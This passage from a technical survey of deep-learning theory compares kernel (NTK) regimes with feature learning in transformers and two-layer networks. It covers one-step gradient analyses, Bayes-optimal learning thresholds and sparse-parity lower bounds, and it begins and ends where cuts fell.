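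The diagonal entries of M sum to at most Σₜ pₜ|xₜ|², which is at most 1 for any T, so the attention gradient has a bound that does not grow with sequence length. For instance, repeating the sequence ten times leaves a and M unchanged. In a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates a hidden state, the corresponding gradient is a sum over T steps and can grow exponentially with T.

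According to Arda and colleagues, K_w does not vanish because the random attention matrices have order-one size, which corresponds to the usual 1/√N scaling of scores. Merging the query and key matrices into W also matters. If W started at zero, attention would be uniform, but M would be the ordinary covariance of the tokens and K_w would generally still be positive. The attention part vanishes under 1/N scaling, as described in the previous section, only when the query and key matrices are separate.

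### The bound on training error

The theorem covers targets that a population of random heads can express through these gradient features. Write φ_c, φ_u and φ_w for the features of one random head, meaning its gradients with respect to c, u and W without the factor 1/√m and the sign cᵢ. The target must have the form

f*(X) = E[φ_c v_c + φ_u·v_u + φ_w·v_w],

where the v's depend on the head's starting weights but not on the input, and a constant ν bounds each of them. Such functions lie in the kernel's function space, the set of functions that kernel regression with K can represent with finite norm. Harder targets need larger ν, and each ρ must be at least as large as the corresponding ν.

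The v's also determine how each head's weights should move. If every head shifts its weights by v/√m (with the sign of cᵢ for u and W), the linearised network's output becomes an average over m heads of terms whose mean is f*(X). Such an average typically differs from its mean by about 1/√m. Requiring this at all n training inputs at once adds a factor of only √(log n), which is the source of the logarithm in the theorem.

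The proof then follows the squared distance between the current weights and these destination weights. A gradient step shrinks that distance by an amount proportional to the loss, apart from some error terms. The distance starts out bounded, so the loss cannot stay high for long. After τ steps of size 1/√τ, the average of all the weights visited has, with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, a mean squared training error of at most a constant times

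D²/√τ + √(D log(n/δ)/m) + √(D³/m), with D = d + log(m/δ′).

These are the optimisation, approximation and linearisation errors. The linearisation error scales as 1/√m because a head that moves by 1/√m has a second-order error of about 1/m, and m such errors with the prefactor 1/√m add up to 1/√m. Its constant factor depends on σ, ν and ρ. If the target is outside the class, the bound also includes the largest gap on the training inputs between the target and the nearest function in the class.

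The required width grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, as Arda and colleagues emphasise, but it is large for other reasons. The table shows what it takes for each term to fall to 0.1 when d = 64 and δ = 0.05, with D taken to be just d and the constant ignored.

| Term | Requirement for 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Optimisation, D²/√τ | 1.7 × 10⁹ steps |
| Approximation, n = 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁵ heads |
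| Approximation, n = 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁵ heads |
| Linearisation, √(D³/m) | 2.6 × 10⁷ heads |

A thousandfold increase in data adds about 40% to the approximation requirement. The linearisation requirement doesn't depend on the data and is over a hundred times larger. It grows with the cube of the token dimension d, so doubling d multiplies it by eight. At d = 64 each head has 4,161 weights, so a one-layer model needs about 109 billion. The table understates the requirement, because with δ′ = 0.05 the logarithm inside D raises D to about 85 and the number of heads to 6.1 × 10⁷.

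The logarithm also depends on fixing the target class in advance. Roughly log n heads have far fewer weights than there are samples once n is large, and in general they cannot fit n arbitrary labels. They can fit these labels because ν stays the same as n grows.

The bound can also depend on sequence length through ν, even though T does not appear in it explicitly. The starting scores have variance at most 1, so random heads spread their attention widely. Averaged over heads, no token gets more than e²/T (about 7.4/T) of the attention. If changing one of the T tokens changes the target by a fixed amount, the features change very little, so ν has to grow roughly in proportion to T (with d fixed).

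### Experiments with and without projection

To test the rates, Arda and colleagues built targets that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, using a teacher that averages over 8,192 random heads. They trained smaller student transformers on 5,000 sequences of 16 tokens, with d = 8 and between 8 and 256 heads, for 4,000 projected steps. The linearisation and approximation errors, which they measured directly, and the lowest training loss all fell at close to the predicted rate of 1/√m.

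The experiment supports the bound's rate more than its size. Even with D = d = 8 and the constant left out, the linearisation term at 256 heads is 1.4, which is too large to be informative.

The runs without projection used a different task. Arda and colleagues generated a series in which each value is 0.9 times the value L steps earlier plus noise, and trained models with 64 units to predict the next value. The transformer saw the last L + 1 values, along with signals marking their positions. As L grew, a simple recurrent network performed worse and its gradients became larger and more erratic, while the transformer's gradients remained stable and its best validation loss stayed roughly constant. The transformer needed more memory, since it has to store the whole window.

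This agrees with the covariance argument but provides little evidence about the kernel regime. The task depends on one token at a known position, and without projection, training could shift attention towards that token. Arda and colleagues tracked gradient norms and validation loss, but not how far the weights moved.

### Staying near the start without projection

A wide enough network can also stay near its starting weights by itself. *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers* (Wu, Chrysos and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary gradient descent converges for a transformer with one attention head, a ReLU layer, an average over tokens and a linear output. Training updates the query, key and value weights.

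The proof relies on α, the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by stacking the last hidden layer's outputs on the n training inputs. If α is positive, the loss cannot level off above zero, because some change in the output weights would always reduce it. If α is also large compared with the initial loss and the size of the weights, training finishes before the features change enough for this argument to fail, and the loss falls at least as fast as (1 − γα²/2)ᵗ, where γ is the step size and t is the number of steps.

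| | Arda and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of width | number of heads | dimension of the single head |
| What limits movement | projection | large width |
| Labels | from a fixed class in the kernel's function space | no such restriction |
| Growth of width with n | log n | n³ with 1/√width scores, n² with 1/width scores |
| Training loss | falls as 1/√τ to a floor set by m | falls exponentially to zero |

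The abstract by Wu and colleagues gives the required width as quadratic in the number of examples, n, and Arda and colleagues repeat this for the standard 1/√width scaling. But the theorem for that scaling requires cubic width, up to logarithms. For 5,000 examples, n³ is 1.25 × 10¹¹. The difference between n³ and log n has much to do with the labels. The n³ result has to cover labels with no pattern, while the log n result uses a target class chosen to suit the kernel.

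Arda and colleagues also object that the earlier proof relies on d ≥ n, a token dimension at least as large as the sample. The explicit condition in Wu and colleagues' general result is on the head's width, which must be at least n. But the data assumptions are also demanding. Different inputs must be nearly unrelated, which is easier to achieve in high dimensions. The theorem's bound on the failure probability also includes a term exp(−Ω((n−1)^(−ĉ)/T)), where ĉ > 0 describes how dissimilar the inputs are. For fixed ĉ this term approaches 1 as n grows, so the guarantee weakens with more data.

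Wu and colleagues also showed that once the attention part of the NTK has vanished under 1/width scaling, the remaining kernel is that of a two-layer ReLU network applied to the average token. This kernel cannot distinguish the sequence (v, −v) from (0, 0), since both average to zero. The kernel of Arda and colleagues can distinguish them if the query is constant, because random heads weight v and −v unequally and the covariance M is zero only for (0, 0).

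In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model converged at much smaller widths than the theorem requires. They trained it on 100 random inputs with random labels, so n³ was a million. It converged at widths of 100, 1,000 and 4,000, and failed only at width 10. The NTK rotated quickly at first and then stayed nearly constant, and it rotated less in wider models.

They also trained a one-layer vision transformer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Compared with 1/√width scaling, 1/width scaling made little difference at width 16 but slowed training severely at width 16,384. The step size was the same at every width, so the slowdown is not evidence against μP, which adjusts the step size with width. Under 1/√width scaling, training converged quickly and the attention maps changed a lot.

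### What frozen attention can learn

Neither theorem bounds the error on new data. In *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023) prove such a bound for a simpler model. They replace softmax with ReLU. They also draw each head's combined query-key matrix at random, freeze it, and train only the value vectors, so the model is a fixed-feature predictor.

With a query token x₀ and tokens x₁, …, x_T, it can learn targets of the form

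f*(X) = (1/T) Σₜ F(x₀, xₜ),

where F is a power series. A complexity measure B adds up the squared coefficients of F, with weights that grow roughly as 4ᵏ for terms of degree k. With n samples and m heads, the test loss exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most order

√B · (√(1/n) + √(d²/(δm))),

up to logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of tokens does not appear, because every token passes through the same heads and the model averages the results.

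The number of samples the bound requires grows quickly with the token dimension d and the target's degree p. For the target that averages (x₀·xₜ)ᵖ over tokens, B is about (4d)ᵖ, so at d = 64 and p = 3 the bound requires tens of millions of samples. The corresponding bound for random features on the concatenated tokens replaces 4d with (T + 2)d, which is far larger for long sequences. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that the concatenated model fails. In experiments with 16 tokens of dimension 16 and equal numbers of trained weights, the concatenated model learned almost nothing about two targets that the model with frozen attention learned well.

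Fu and colleagues noticed that trained query-key matrices in the language model BERT resemble the identity more than noise around zero. A head with the identity matrix scores tokens by their similarity to the query. They then centred the distribution of the frozen random matrices on the identity instead of zero. With this change, the sample bound for targets built from (x₀·xₜ)ᵖ no longer grew with d, for fixed p and fixed accuracy. In experiments, the centred version did better on a target of this kind, while the original did better on averages of (β·xₜ)² and (β·xₜ)⁴, where β is a fixed direction.

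A good choice of frozen attention can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. However, the best choice depends on the target, and a fixed-feature method must set the attention before using any labels. Training the attention might remove this difficulty, but an upper bound for frozen attention cannot show whether it does.

### A scaling law for lazy transformers

The same limitation affects the most ambitious result of this kind. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, derives a law for how the test error of a deep transformer falls with training compute. (This is Chiwun Yang, not the Greg Yang of μP.) The derivation assumes that each layer's kernel is well-conditioned at the start and uses a very large feed-forward width to keep it so. With L layers and sequences of length T, that width must be at least of order

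n³ T⁵ e^(Cd) / (ω⁶ λ⁶ δ³ L²),

where λ is the smallest kernel eigenvalue across layers, after rescaling, C is a small constant, and ω is a multiplier on each layer's output. Yang highlights the L² in the denominator as a sign that depth reduces the need for width. However, the theorem also sets ω proportional to 1/(LT²), apart from factors of d and logarithms. Substituting this in turns the dependence into L⁴T¹⁷, if λ stays fixed. For 16 tokens, T¹⁷ alone is 3 × 10²⁰.

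According to the law, excess test error first falls exponentially with compute. Once compute exceeds about n⁷, the error falls more slowly, as compute to the power −1/7, so halving it takes 128 times the compute. The seventh power comes from multiplying a model size of n³, a training time of n³ and a batch size of up to n. Three of the seven powers therefore come from the cubic width condition, which keeps training in the kernel regime.

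Yang compared the law with GPT-2 and Pythia language models trained with AdamW on next-token prediction. The theorems assume gradient flow on squared error and far wider models, so Yang treats the comparison as qualitative. For a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the late part of the curve had an exponent of −0.087, compared with a predicted −0.143.

The upper bounds come with lower bounds, but the lower bound on optimisation applies to the linearised loss. It limits how fast kernel training can go, but doesn't settle whether a transformer whose attention changes substantially during training would need less compute. Yang acknowledges that the approximation excludes feature learning in attention and calls the law a "lazy-regime baseline" for theories that include such learning to improve on. These theorems show that gradient descent can reduce training error for targets suited to the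 kernel, under conditions that keep attention almost fixed, but none of them proves an advantage for letting attention change more.

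## One gradient step in a two-layer network

For two-layer networks, theorists have proved a separation between training and kernel methods, even when training takes only one gradient step. In the standard setting, an input is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the target is a single-index function

f*(x) = g(β·x),

where β is an unknown unit vector and g is a function of one variable. The width m, the dimension d and the number of samples n all grow in proportion. In this linear-width regime the network has many neurons, but not so many that it has to become a kernel method.

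### What a kernel learns from n samples

A kernel is rotation-invariant if rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. The NTK of a fully connected network of any depth has this property when the initial weights are Gaussian. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved two results about such kernels in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, for inputs uniform on a sphere of radius √d, which in high dimension is close to the Gaussian case. With fewer than d^(k+1−δ) samples, for any fixed δ > 0, no method using the kernel can do better than the best polynomial of degree k, up to a vanishing error. With somewhat more than d^k samples, and under mild conditions on the kernel, kernel ridge regression (kernel regression with a penalty on large solutions) does as well as that polynomial.

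A counting argument explains the barrier. A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, xᵢ), one per training input. The cubic functions on the sphere that are orthogonal to all lower-degree ones form a space of dimension

B = d(d − 1)(d + 4)/6,

which is 1.67 × 10⁸ at d = 1,000. Neither the kernel nor the inputs favour any orientation in this space. So n functions capture, on average, at most a fraction n/B of the variance of a given cubic component, even with the best possible weights. A million samples capture at most 0.6% of it, and capturing half takes at least 84 million. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single coordinate, but it costs a kernel as much as any other cubic.

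Training can avoid this limitation. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradient descent on a single neuron learns the target σ(β·x) from order d log d samples, under technical conditions on σ. If σ is not a polynomial, the kernels' error stays bounded away from zero when the number of samples is any fixed power of d. This separates the trained neuron from the kernels, although the neuron is given the target's exact nonlinearity from the start.

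In the linear-width regime, n is proportional to d, so kernels learn only the linear part of the target. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) states this limit for ridge regression on Gaussian inputs, using the network's random features, its initial NTK, or a smooth rotation-invariant kernel. The error of each method is therefore at least the variance of the target's nonlinear part.

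### Why the first gradient is nearly rank one

Ba and colleagues train the two-layer network from the first section, (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with entries of wⱼ of variance 1/d and output weights aⱼ of variance 1/m. This is the mean-field scaling, so the initial output is close to zero and the error on example i is close to −yᵢ. One step of size η (after rescaling for width) then changes neuron j by about

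η aⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The number wⱼ·xᵢ is approximately a standard Gaussian z. Replace σ′ by its mean, c₁ = E[σ′(z)], and the change becomes

η c₁ aⱼ v, with v = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ.

Every neuron moves along the same vector v, and only the amount aⱼ differs, so the matrix of these updates has rank one.

The part of σ′ left over after subtracting its mean gives each neuron a further push, which can be as long as the shared one. But it points in a different direction for each neuron, so these pushes do not build up across the matrix. Ba and colleagues proved that the largest singular value of the remainder is smaller than that of the whole gradient by a factor of about √n, up to logarithms. (In the transformers of Bordelon and colleagues, by contrast, the first step gives the queries and keys almost no signal.)

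The vector v points partly along β. The components of x orthogonal to β are independent of the label, so v has mean g₁β, where g₁ = E[z g(z)] measures the linear part of g. Sampling adds noise of squared length about (d/n)E[y²]. The squared cosine between v and β is therefore about

g₁² / (g₁² + (d/n)E[y²]).

If the target has variance 1, half of it linear, and n = 4d, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

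The updated weight matrix is thus the random initial matrix plus a rank-one "spike". The spike shows up as a separate singular value only if it is strong enough, and the condition is

η c₁ √(g₁² + (d/n)E[y²]) > (m/d)^(1/4)

when the labels contain no noise. Below the threshold, the top singular vector has no alignment with β in the limit. In the example with m = 2d, the spike appears at ηc₁ = 1.37, and at ηc₁ = 3 the squared alignment is 0.56.

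### How the step size decides what the features gain

A spike can be visible even when the network can't learn anything nonlinear. Since aⱼ is about 1/√m, the step shifts a neuron's input wⱼ·x by about η/√m. If η stays constant as the network grows, this shift vanishes. σ is nearly linear over such a short distance, so the features gain only a linear function of the input.

Ba and colleagues made this precise for odd σ. They refit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data, so the new features are independent of the samples used in the fit. After any fixed number of constant-size steps, the test error equals that of a noisy linear model, so it stays above the kernel floor. One step still lowers the error relative to the initial random features whenever c₁, g₁ and η are all nonzero, but this gain disappears as m/d goes to infinity.

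*Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (Corti, Pacelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a two-layer network whose weights are drawn from a Bayesian posterior rather than trained by gradient descent. The network's width is proportional to the sample size, and its output is scaled by the standard 1/√width. The hidden weights become correlated in a way that depends on the data, and the distance between the two classes' average features changes. But the average prediction is still that of a kernel method, with the original kernel multiplied by a constant.

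With η of order √m, which corresponds to μP, the shift in each neuron's input is of order one. The features then look like σ(κⱼ β·x + noise), with a different strength κⱼ for each neuron, and the output weights can combine them into a nonlinear function of β·x. Ba and colleagues bound the resulting error through

τ* = min over κ of E[(g(z) − E_ξ σ(κz + ξ))²],

where z and ξ are independent standard Gaussians and E_ξ averages over ξ. The inner average is what many neurons of strength κ produce together. For bounded σ and n/d above some constant, the test error is at most

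10τ* + C(√(τ* d/n) + d/n).

The error after one step is therefore below the kernel floor if 10τ* is below the floor and n/d is large enough. When g and σ are both the error function erf, averaging over ξ turns erf(κz + ξ) into erf(κz/√3). Choosing κ = √3 then makes τ* zero, and the error falls at rate d/n. The error also falls below the floor when g and σ are both tanh.

This result is better than any method covered by the lower bound can achieve, but the possible improvement is small. A linear predictor already explains 91% of the variance of the erf target, so the kernels leave only 9% unexplained. Ba and colleagues also stress that the result holds only for particular pairs of g and σ, and that learning a good representation generally takes more than one step.

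Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied step sizes between the two extremes in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*. They proved that the features acquire several spikes, each corresponding to a polynomial feature. The kth power of v·x enters each feature with size about (η/√m)ᵏ. Because this term has the same form for every neuron and input, it contributes a singular value of about m(η/√m)ᵏ to the feature matrix. The random part contributes about √m, so the kth spike emerges once η grows faster than m^((k−1)/(2k)). Moniri and Hassani (2026) give the same threshold in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*.

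| Step size η | Shift in a neuron's input | What the features gain |
|---|---|---|
| constant | m^(−0.5) | linear function of v·x |
| m^0.3 | m^(−0.2) | powers 1 and 2 of v·x |
| m^0.4 | m^(−0.1) | powers 1 to 4 of v·x |
| √m | order one | general nonlinear functions of v·x |

For the last row, *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) replaces Ba and colleagues' upper bound on the test error with a precise formula.

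### Targets that one step misses

All of this depends on g₁ being nonzero. If g has no linear part, v is pure noise and no step size will help. The information exponent of g generalizes this condition using the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. It is the degree of the lowest-degree polynomial in this list that correlates with g, which is 1 for tanh, 2 for z² − 1 and 3 for z³ − 3z.

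For exponent k, a neuron's expected gradient has a component along β proportional to (w·β)^(k−1). At initialisation w·β is about 1/√d, so this signal has size d^(−(k−1)/2), while sampling noise has size √(d/n). The two are equal when n = dᵏ. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) relates the batch size needed for one large step to k in this way. A purely cubic target therefore needs about d³ samples, the same power of d as a kernel needs, so a single step has no advantage over a kernel when the target has no linear part.

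The information exponent was first used to measure how hard it is to learn from one fresh sample at a time, and *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (2024) relates it to batch size and the number of steps. The exponent does not limit all gradient methods. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), gradient descent that used the same batch twice found, in two steps, a direction that one-pass training missed entirely.

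### What a second step adds

Moniri and Hassani proved that reuse has the same benefit at linear width. They take two steps of sizes m^α₁ and m^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2 and a polynomial activation. During the second step each neuron has already moved along v, so σ′(wⱼ·x) depends on v·x. Expanding it in powers of v·x gives new directions

v_q = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (v·xᵢ)^q xᵢ, for q = 1, 2, and so on.

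Here v·xᵢ is the prediction of a linear estimator fitted in the first step, and the second step reweights the examples by powers of that prediction. The number of new directions that stand out from the noise is α₂/(1/2 − α₁) rounded down, up to a cap set by the activation's degree. For α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, there are two. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, there are none, and two steps on the same batch amount to one step of size η₁ + η₂.

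Reusing the batch matters because v contains the term yᵢxᵢ/n. The squared length of xᵢ is about d, so the prediction v·xᵢ contains (d/n)yᵢ, a scaled copy of the example's own label. Take the noiseless target y = z³ − 3z, with z = β·x. The label is uncorrelated with z, so the first step does not find the direction β. But v₂ contains the cube of the label, and E[z y³] = 324, so the inner product of v₂ with β tends to the nonzero value 324(d/n)². With a fresh batch, the prediction contains no copy of the example's own label, and Moniri and Hassani proved that the inner product then tends to zero for every q.

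Their simulation of this cubic target used 40,000 samples in dimension 14,000 and 20,000 tanh neurons. The second singular vector of the weights aligned with β when the batch was reused, but no singular vector did with fresh batches. By the counting argument, a rotation-invariant kernel would need more than 2 × 10¹¹ samples to capture half of a cubic target in that dimension. This comparison does not yet establish a separation in test error, because the theorems on the second step describe how the weights align and do not bound the error of the final predictor.

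### Deep linear networks: when one step is worth taking

Gaussian inputs with independent entries have no preferred direction. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, asked when one step helps if the inputs do have one. They removed the nonlinearity, which allowed them to treat any depth. In the limit of infinite width, one gradient step changes the kernel K of layer ℓ's features on the training inputs to

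K + (η² s_ℓ/n²) K y yᵀ K, with s_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

The update is again a rank-one spike, and it is 385 times as strong in layer ten as in layer one.

Ridge regression with the new kernel gives exactly the old ridge predictor multiplied by a number c ≥ 1. Ridge regression shrinks its predictions to limit the effect of noise, and c partly reverses the shrinkage. A strong update and a small penalty restore the unpenalized fit in the directions in which the data vary most, but still shrink it in the others. If η²ℓ³ is much smaller than d, c tends to 1, so the predictor does not change in the limit.

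Suppose the inputs have extra variance γ along one direction, whose cosine with the target direction is ρ. Let Δ be the variance of the label noise and ψ = n/d, which is below 1. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that one step improves on the best-tuned ridge regression if

(1 + γψ)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/Δ < (1 + γψ)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³).

The quantity in the middle is the signal-to-noise ratio. For ψ = 0.2, the window runs from 0.13 to 0.48 when γ = 10 and from 1.13 to 1.69 when γ = 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so one step may also help outside the window. But if γ = 0 or ρ = 0, they proved that no combination of step size and penalty beats ordinary ridge regression with the right penalty.

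In these theorems, gradient descent has an advantage over only one particular fixed-feature method. Since c tends to a constant, ridge regression on the raw inputs would achieve the same error if its predictions were multiplied by a tuned number.

### A threshold for any learner

The kernel barrier limits one class of methods, and the one-step and two-step theorems describe particular training procedures. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, instead ask what anyone could learn from the data with unlimited computation. The labels come from a teacher network whose width is proportional to d,

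y = Σᵢ sᵢ σ(uᵢ·x) + noise of variance Δ,

and the learner knows everything except the hidden directions uᵢ. The number of samples is much larger than d. A direction can be recovered only if its own signal-to-noise ratio satisfies

(n/d) sᵢ² / (Δ + ε) > λ_σ,

where ε is the lowest achievable test error and λ_σ depends only on the activation. Features that remain unlearned act as noise for the others, which is why ε appears next to Δ.

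For the activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, the formula gives λ_σ ≈ 1.46. A feature with sᵢ² = 0.01 and total noise Δ + ε = 0.1 can then be learned only if n > 14.6d. At the threshold, the overlap between the true direction and a typical guess consistent with the data jumps from zero to about 0.65. As n grows, features become learnable in order of strength, strongest first, and the error falls in steps. If the ith strength is proportional to 1/i, the number of learnable features grows as √(n/d), so doubling it takes four times the data.

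The activation here has information exponent 3, yet the required sample size for a feature of fixed strength is only linear in d. The d³ samples that one gradient step needs on a cubic target therefore reflect a limitation of that procedure rather than a lack of information in the data.

Nguyen and Barbier derived the threshold with a heuristic method from statistical physics and did not prove it. The result requires an activation with no z² − 1 component, a condition all odd functions meet. Their numerical checks of the optimal error agree with the formula, but the simulations start with the features predicted to be learnable already in place, so they do not test where the threshold lies.

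Gradient descent may not reach this limit. Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that Adam follows the same rule with a higher threshold. They trained student networks on a teacher network with 100 neurons in dimension 200. For students near the predicted width, test error fell at close to the optimal rate. Wider students did worse because they fitted directions that the data could not determine. With the most data, the weakest features, about 5% of the total, remained unlearned. The experiments do not show whether this comes from a higher threshold for Adam or from the training settings.

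## Sparse parity: what fixed features cannot represent

The lower bound of Ghorbani and colleagues covers kernels that treat all directions alike, on high-dimensional inputs with no preferred direction. Parity functions allow a stronger result that covers every set of features fixed in advance, and its proof takes only a few lines.

An input x is now a string of n bits, each +1 or −1. A hidden set S contains k of the n positions, and the label is the product of the bits at those positions,

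χ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ,

which is +1 if an even number of them are −1. The learner knows n and k and has to find S. Theorists call this problem k-parity, or sparse parity when k is small. With n = 100 and k = 4 there are C(100, 4) = 3,921,225 candidate sets. Forty random examples almost always contain enough information to single out the right one, because a wrong set matches each label only half the time. The difficulty is to find it without trying millions of candidates.

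### The counting bound

If every input is equally likely, the parities are orthonormal, meaning that E[χ_S χ_S′] is 1 if S = S′ and 0 otherwise. When S = S′, the product is χ_S² = 1. When the sets differ, the bits in both sets square to 1, which leaves the product of the bits that are in exactly one of them. These bits are independent with mean zero, so their product also has mean zero.

Now fix p features before choosing S. The linear predictors over these features form a space of dimension q ≤ p. Let e₁, …, e_q be an orthonormal basis of that space. The best predictor of χ_S is its projection onto the space, and the squared error that remains is

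1 − Σⱼ E[χ_S eⱼ]².

Next, add up the captured part over all sets S of size k. Since the parities are orthonormal, Bessel's inequality gives Σ_S E[χ_S eⱼ]² ≤ E[eⱼ²] = 1 for each j. The q basis functions together therefore capture at most q ≤ p, shared among C(n, k) parities, and

average squared error ≥ 1 − p/C(n, k).

A predictor that always outputs zero has error 1. The table gives the bound for n = 100.

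| k | Number of parities | Error with p = 10,000 is at least | p needed for an average error of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.938 | 80,850 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 0.997 | 1.96 million |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.9998 | 37.6 million |

The bound holds even for the best possible weights on the features, so more data or longer training cannot help. It also holds for every draw of random features. For the NTK of a finite network, p is the number of weights in the network.

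An infinitely wide network has infinitely many features, so here p is the number of training examples instead. As in the previous section's counting argument, a kernel predictor combines one function per training input. The inputs do not depend on S, so these p functions count as features fixed in advance, and the same bound applies for any kernel. At k = 4, kernel regression needs about two million examples to halve the average error.

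The bound is an average over S, so a kernel can still do well on one particular S. For example, the kernel χ_S(x)χ_S(x′) represents χ_S exactly. But if a kernel is unchanged when the positions of both inputs are permuted in the same way, its expected error is the same for every S, and the bound holds for each parity separately. The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network with Gaussian weights has this symmetry.

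*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) uses the counting bound and a version that limits the size of the predictor instead of the number of features. Let B be the norm of the weights times the largest norm of a feature vector. A kernel method of any dimension needs B² of at least order γ³ C(n, k) to improve on the zero predictor by γ on every k-parity.

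### Why uniform inputs also defeat gradient descent

The same calculation bounds how much a network's gradient depends on S. Let gⱼ(x) be the derivative of the network's output with respect to weight j. For squared loss, S enters that weight's gradient only through E[χ_S gⱼ]. By Bessel's inequality, the square of this expectation, averaged over S, is at most E[gⱼ²]/C(n, k). With n = 100 and k = 4, the part of the gradient that depends on S is typically no more than 1/1,980 of the size of gⱼ. Sampling noise hides a signal this small in any one weight's gradient unless the learner has millions of examples.

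Published estimates of how many samples or gradient steps training needs differ by a factor of n. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) estimates that SGD needs at least order nᵏ samples. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that fully connected networks of bounded width and depth, with rotationally invariant starting weights, need at least order n^(k−1) online gradient steps for k ≥ 2. Both estimates have k in the exponent, as is the case for kernels.

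Arguments of this type show that any given algorithm fails on some parity, but not that it fails on a particular one, such as the product of all n bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with perturbed gradients, learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above some minimal size.

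To separate networks from kernels, theorists therefore changed the inputs so that the gradient reveals S.

### Inputs that point to the hidden bits

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) studies the parity of k hidden bits, where k is odd and S is the set of hidden bits. With probability ½, the whole input is uniform. Otherwise, the bits outside S are still uniform, but the bits in S are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. The label is always the parity of the bits in S. Since k is odd, the label in the second case equals the common value of the hidden bits. Over both cases, each hidden bit has correlation ½ with the label, and every other bit has correlation zero.

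The network has 2q hidden neurons and trains on the exact average loss over the distribution, with a penalty on large weights. At the first step, the penalty and the step size exactly cancel the initial hidden weights, leaving only the gradient. For at least an order-1/√k fraction of the neurons, the new weights are nearly equal on the hidden bits and nearly zero elsewhere. Such a neuron computes a function of the sum Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ. This sum determines the parity, so the output weights can combine neurons with different slopes into the zigzag function that maps the sum to the parity. Afterwards the hidden weights barely move. As *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) observes, this distribution makes some neurons good enough after a single step, as in the one-step results of the previous section.

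Fixed features cannot adapt in this way. Daniely and Malach measure error by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), which is 1 for the zero predictor. For p features with values between −1 and 1, weights of norm at most B and k ≤ n/16, they proved that some S leaves a loss of at least

½ − √(p/2) · B/2ᵏ.

The number of features or the norm of the weights must therefore grow exponentially in k. The bound starts at ½ because it covers only the uniform half of the examples. On the other half, a linear predictor that sums the hidden bits classifies every example correctly.

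For the network, the theorem asks for k of at most order n^(1/10) and q of at least order k⁷ log k. These conditions alone do not make the error small. After T steps the guaranteed loss is of order

k¹⁰/q + k⁸/√q + qk/√n + k²√q/T.

The second term is small only if q is well above k¹⁶, and the third only if n is well above q²k². Together, these conditions require n to exceed about k³⁴. For k = 7, that is 5 × 10²⁸ bits if the constants are 1. The separation holds asymptotically, with k growing as a very small power of n, and does not cover realistic sizes.

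A learner could also find S from unlabelled inputs alone, because two bits in S agree more often than other pairs of bits do. Features fixed beforehand cannot depend on those inputs.

### Must the tangent kernel do better than guessing?

In this example, fixed features still do much better than predicting zero. Malach and colleagues asked whether this is necessary for gradient descent to succeed. It would be if gradient descent could only amplify a small advantage that the NTK already has at the start. They define the *edge* of a predictor as the zero predictor's loss minus the predictor's own loss. With squared loss ½(f − y)² and labels ±1, the zero predictor has loss ½, so no edge can exceed ½.

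The answer depends on the network's initial output. Suppose it is zero on every input. Suppose also that gradient descent reaches a loss below ½ with any gradient estimates that are within a distance τ of the true gradients. Malach and colleagues proved that some predictor in the NTK at initialisation then has an edge of at least

τ²/(2C²),

where C² bounds the squared norm of the network's gradient plus its squared output. Estimating a gradient from N examples gives an accuracy of about C/√N, so the guaranteed edge is roughly 1/(2N). For 10,000 examples this is 0.00005.

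The proof uses the true gradient at the first step. If this gradient were shorter than τ, zero would be an allowed estimate of it, and training might never leave the starting point. So the gradient has length at least τ. Moving the linearised model a distance a against the gradient lowers the loss by at least aτ − a²C²/2, and setting a = τ/C² gives the result.

The edge can be almost this small even when the network learns perfectly. In Malach and colleagues' example, a fraction α of the inputs have independent bits with mean ½, and the rest are uniform. The correlation with the label is α/2^(k−1) for a hidden bit and α/2^(k+1) for any other. Their network starts as a linear predictor and switches to the parity of all bits whose weights pass a threshold. One gradient step pushes only the hidden bits over it, and the loss falls to zero. By the counting bound, however, any p features fixed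 in advance have an edge of at most

α/2 + p/(2C(n, k))

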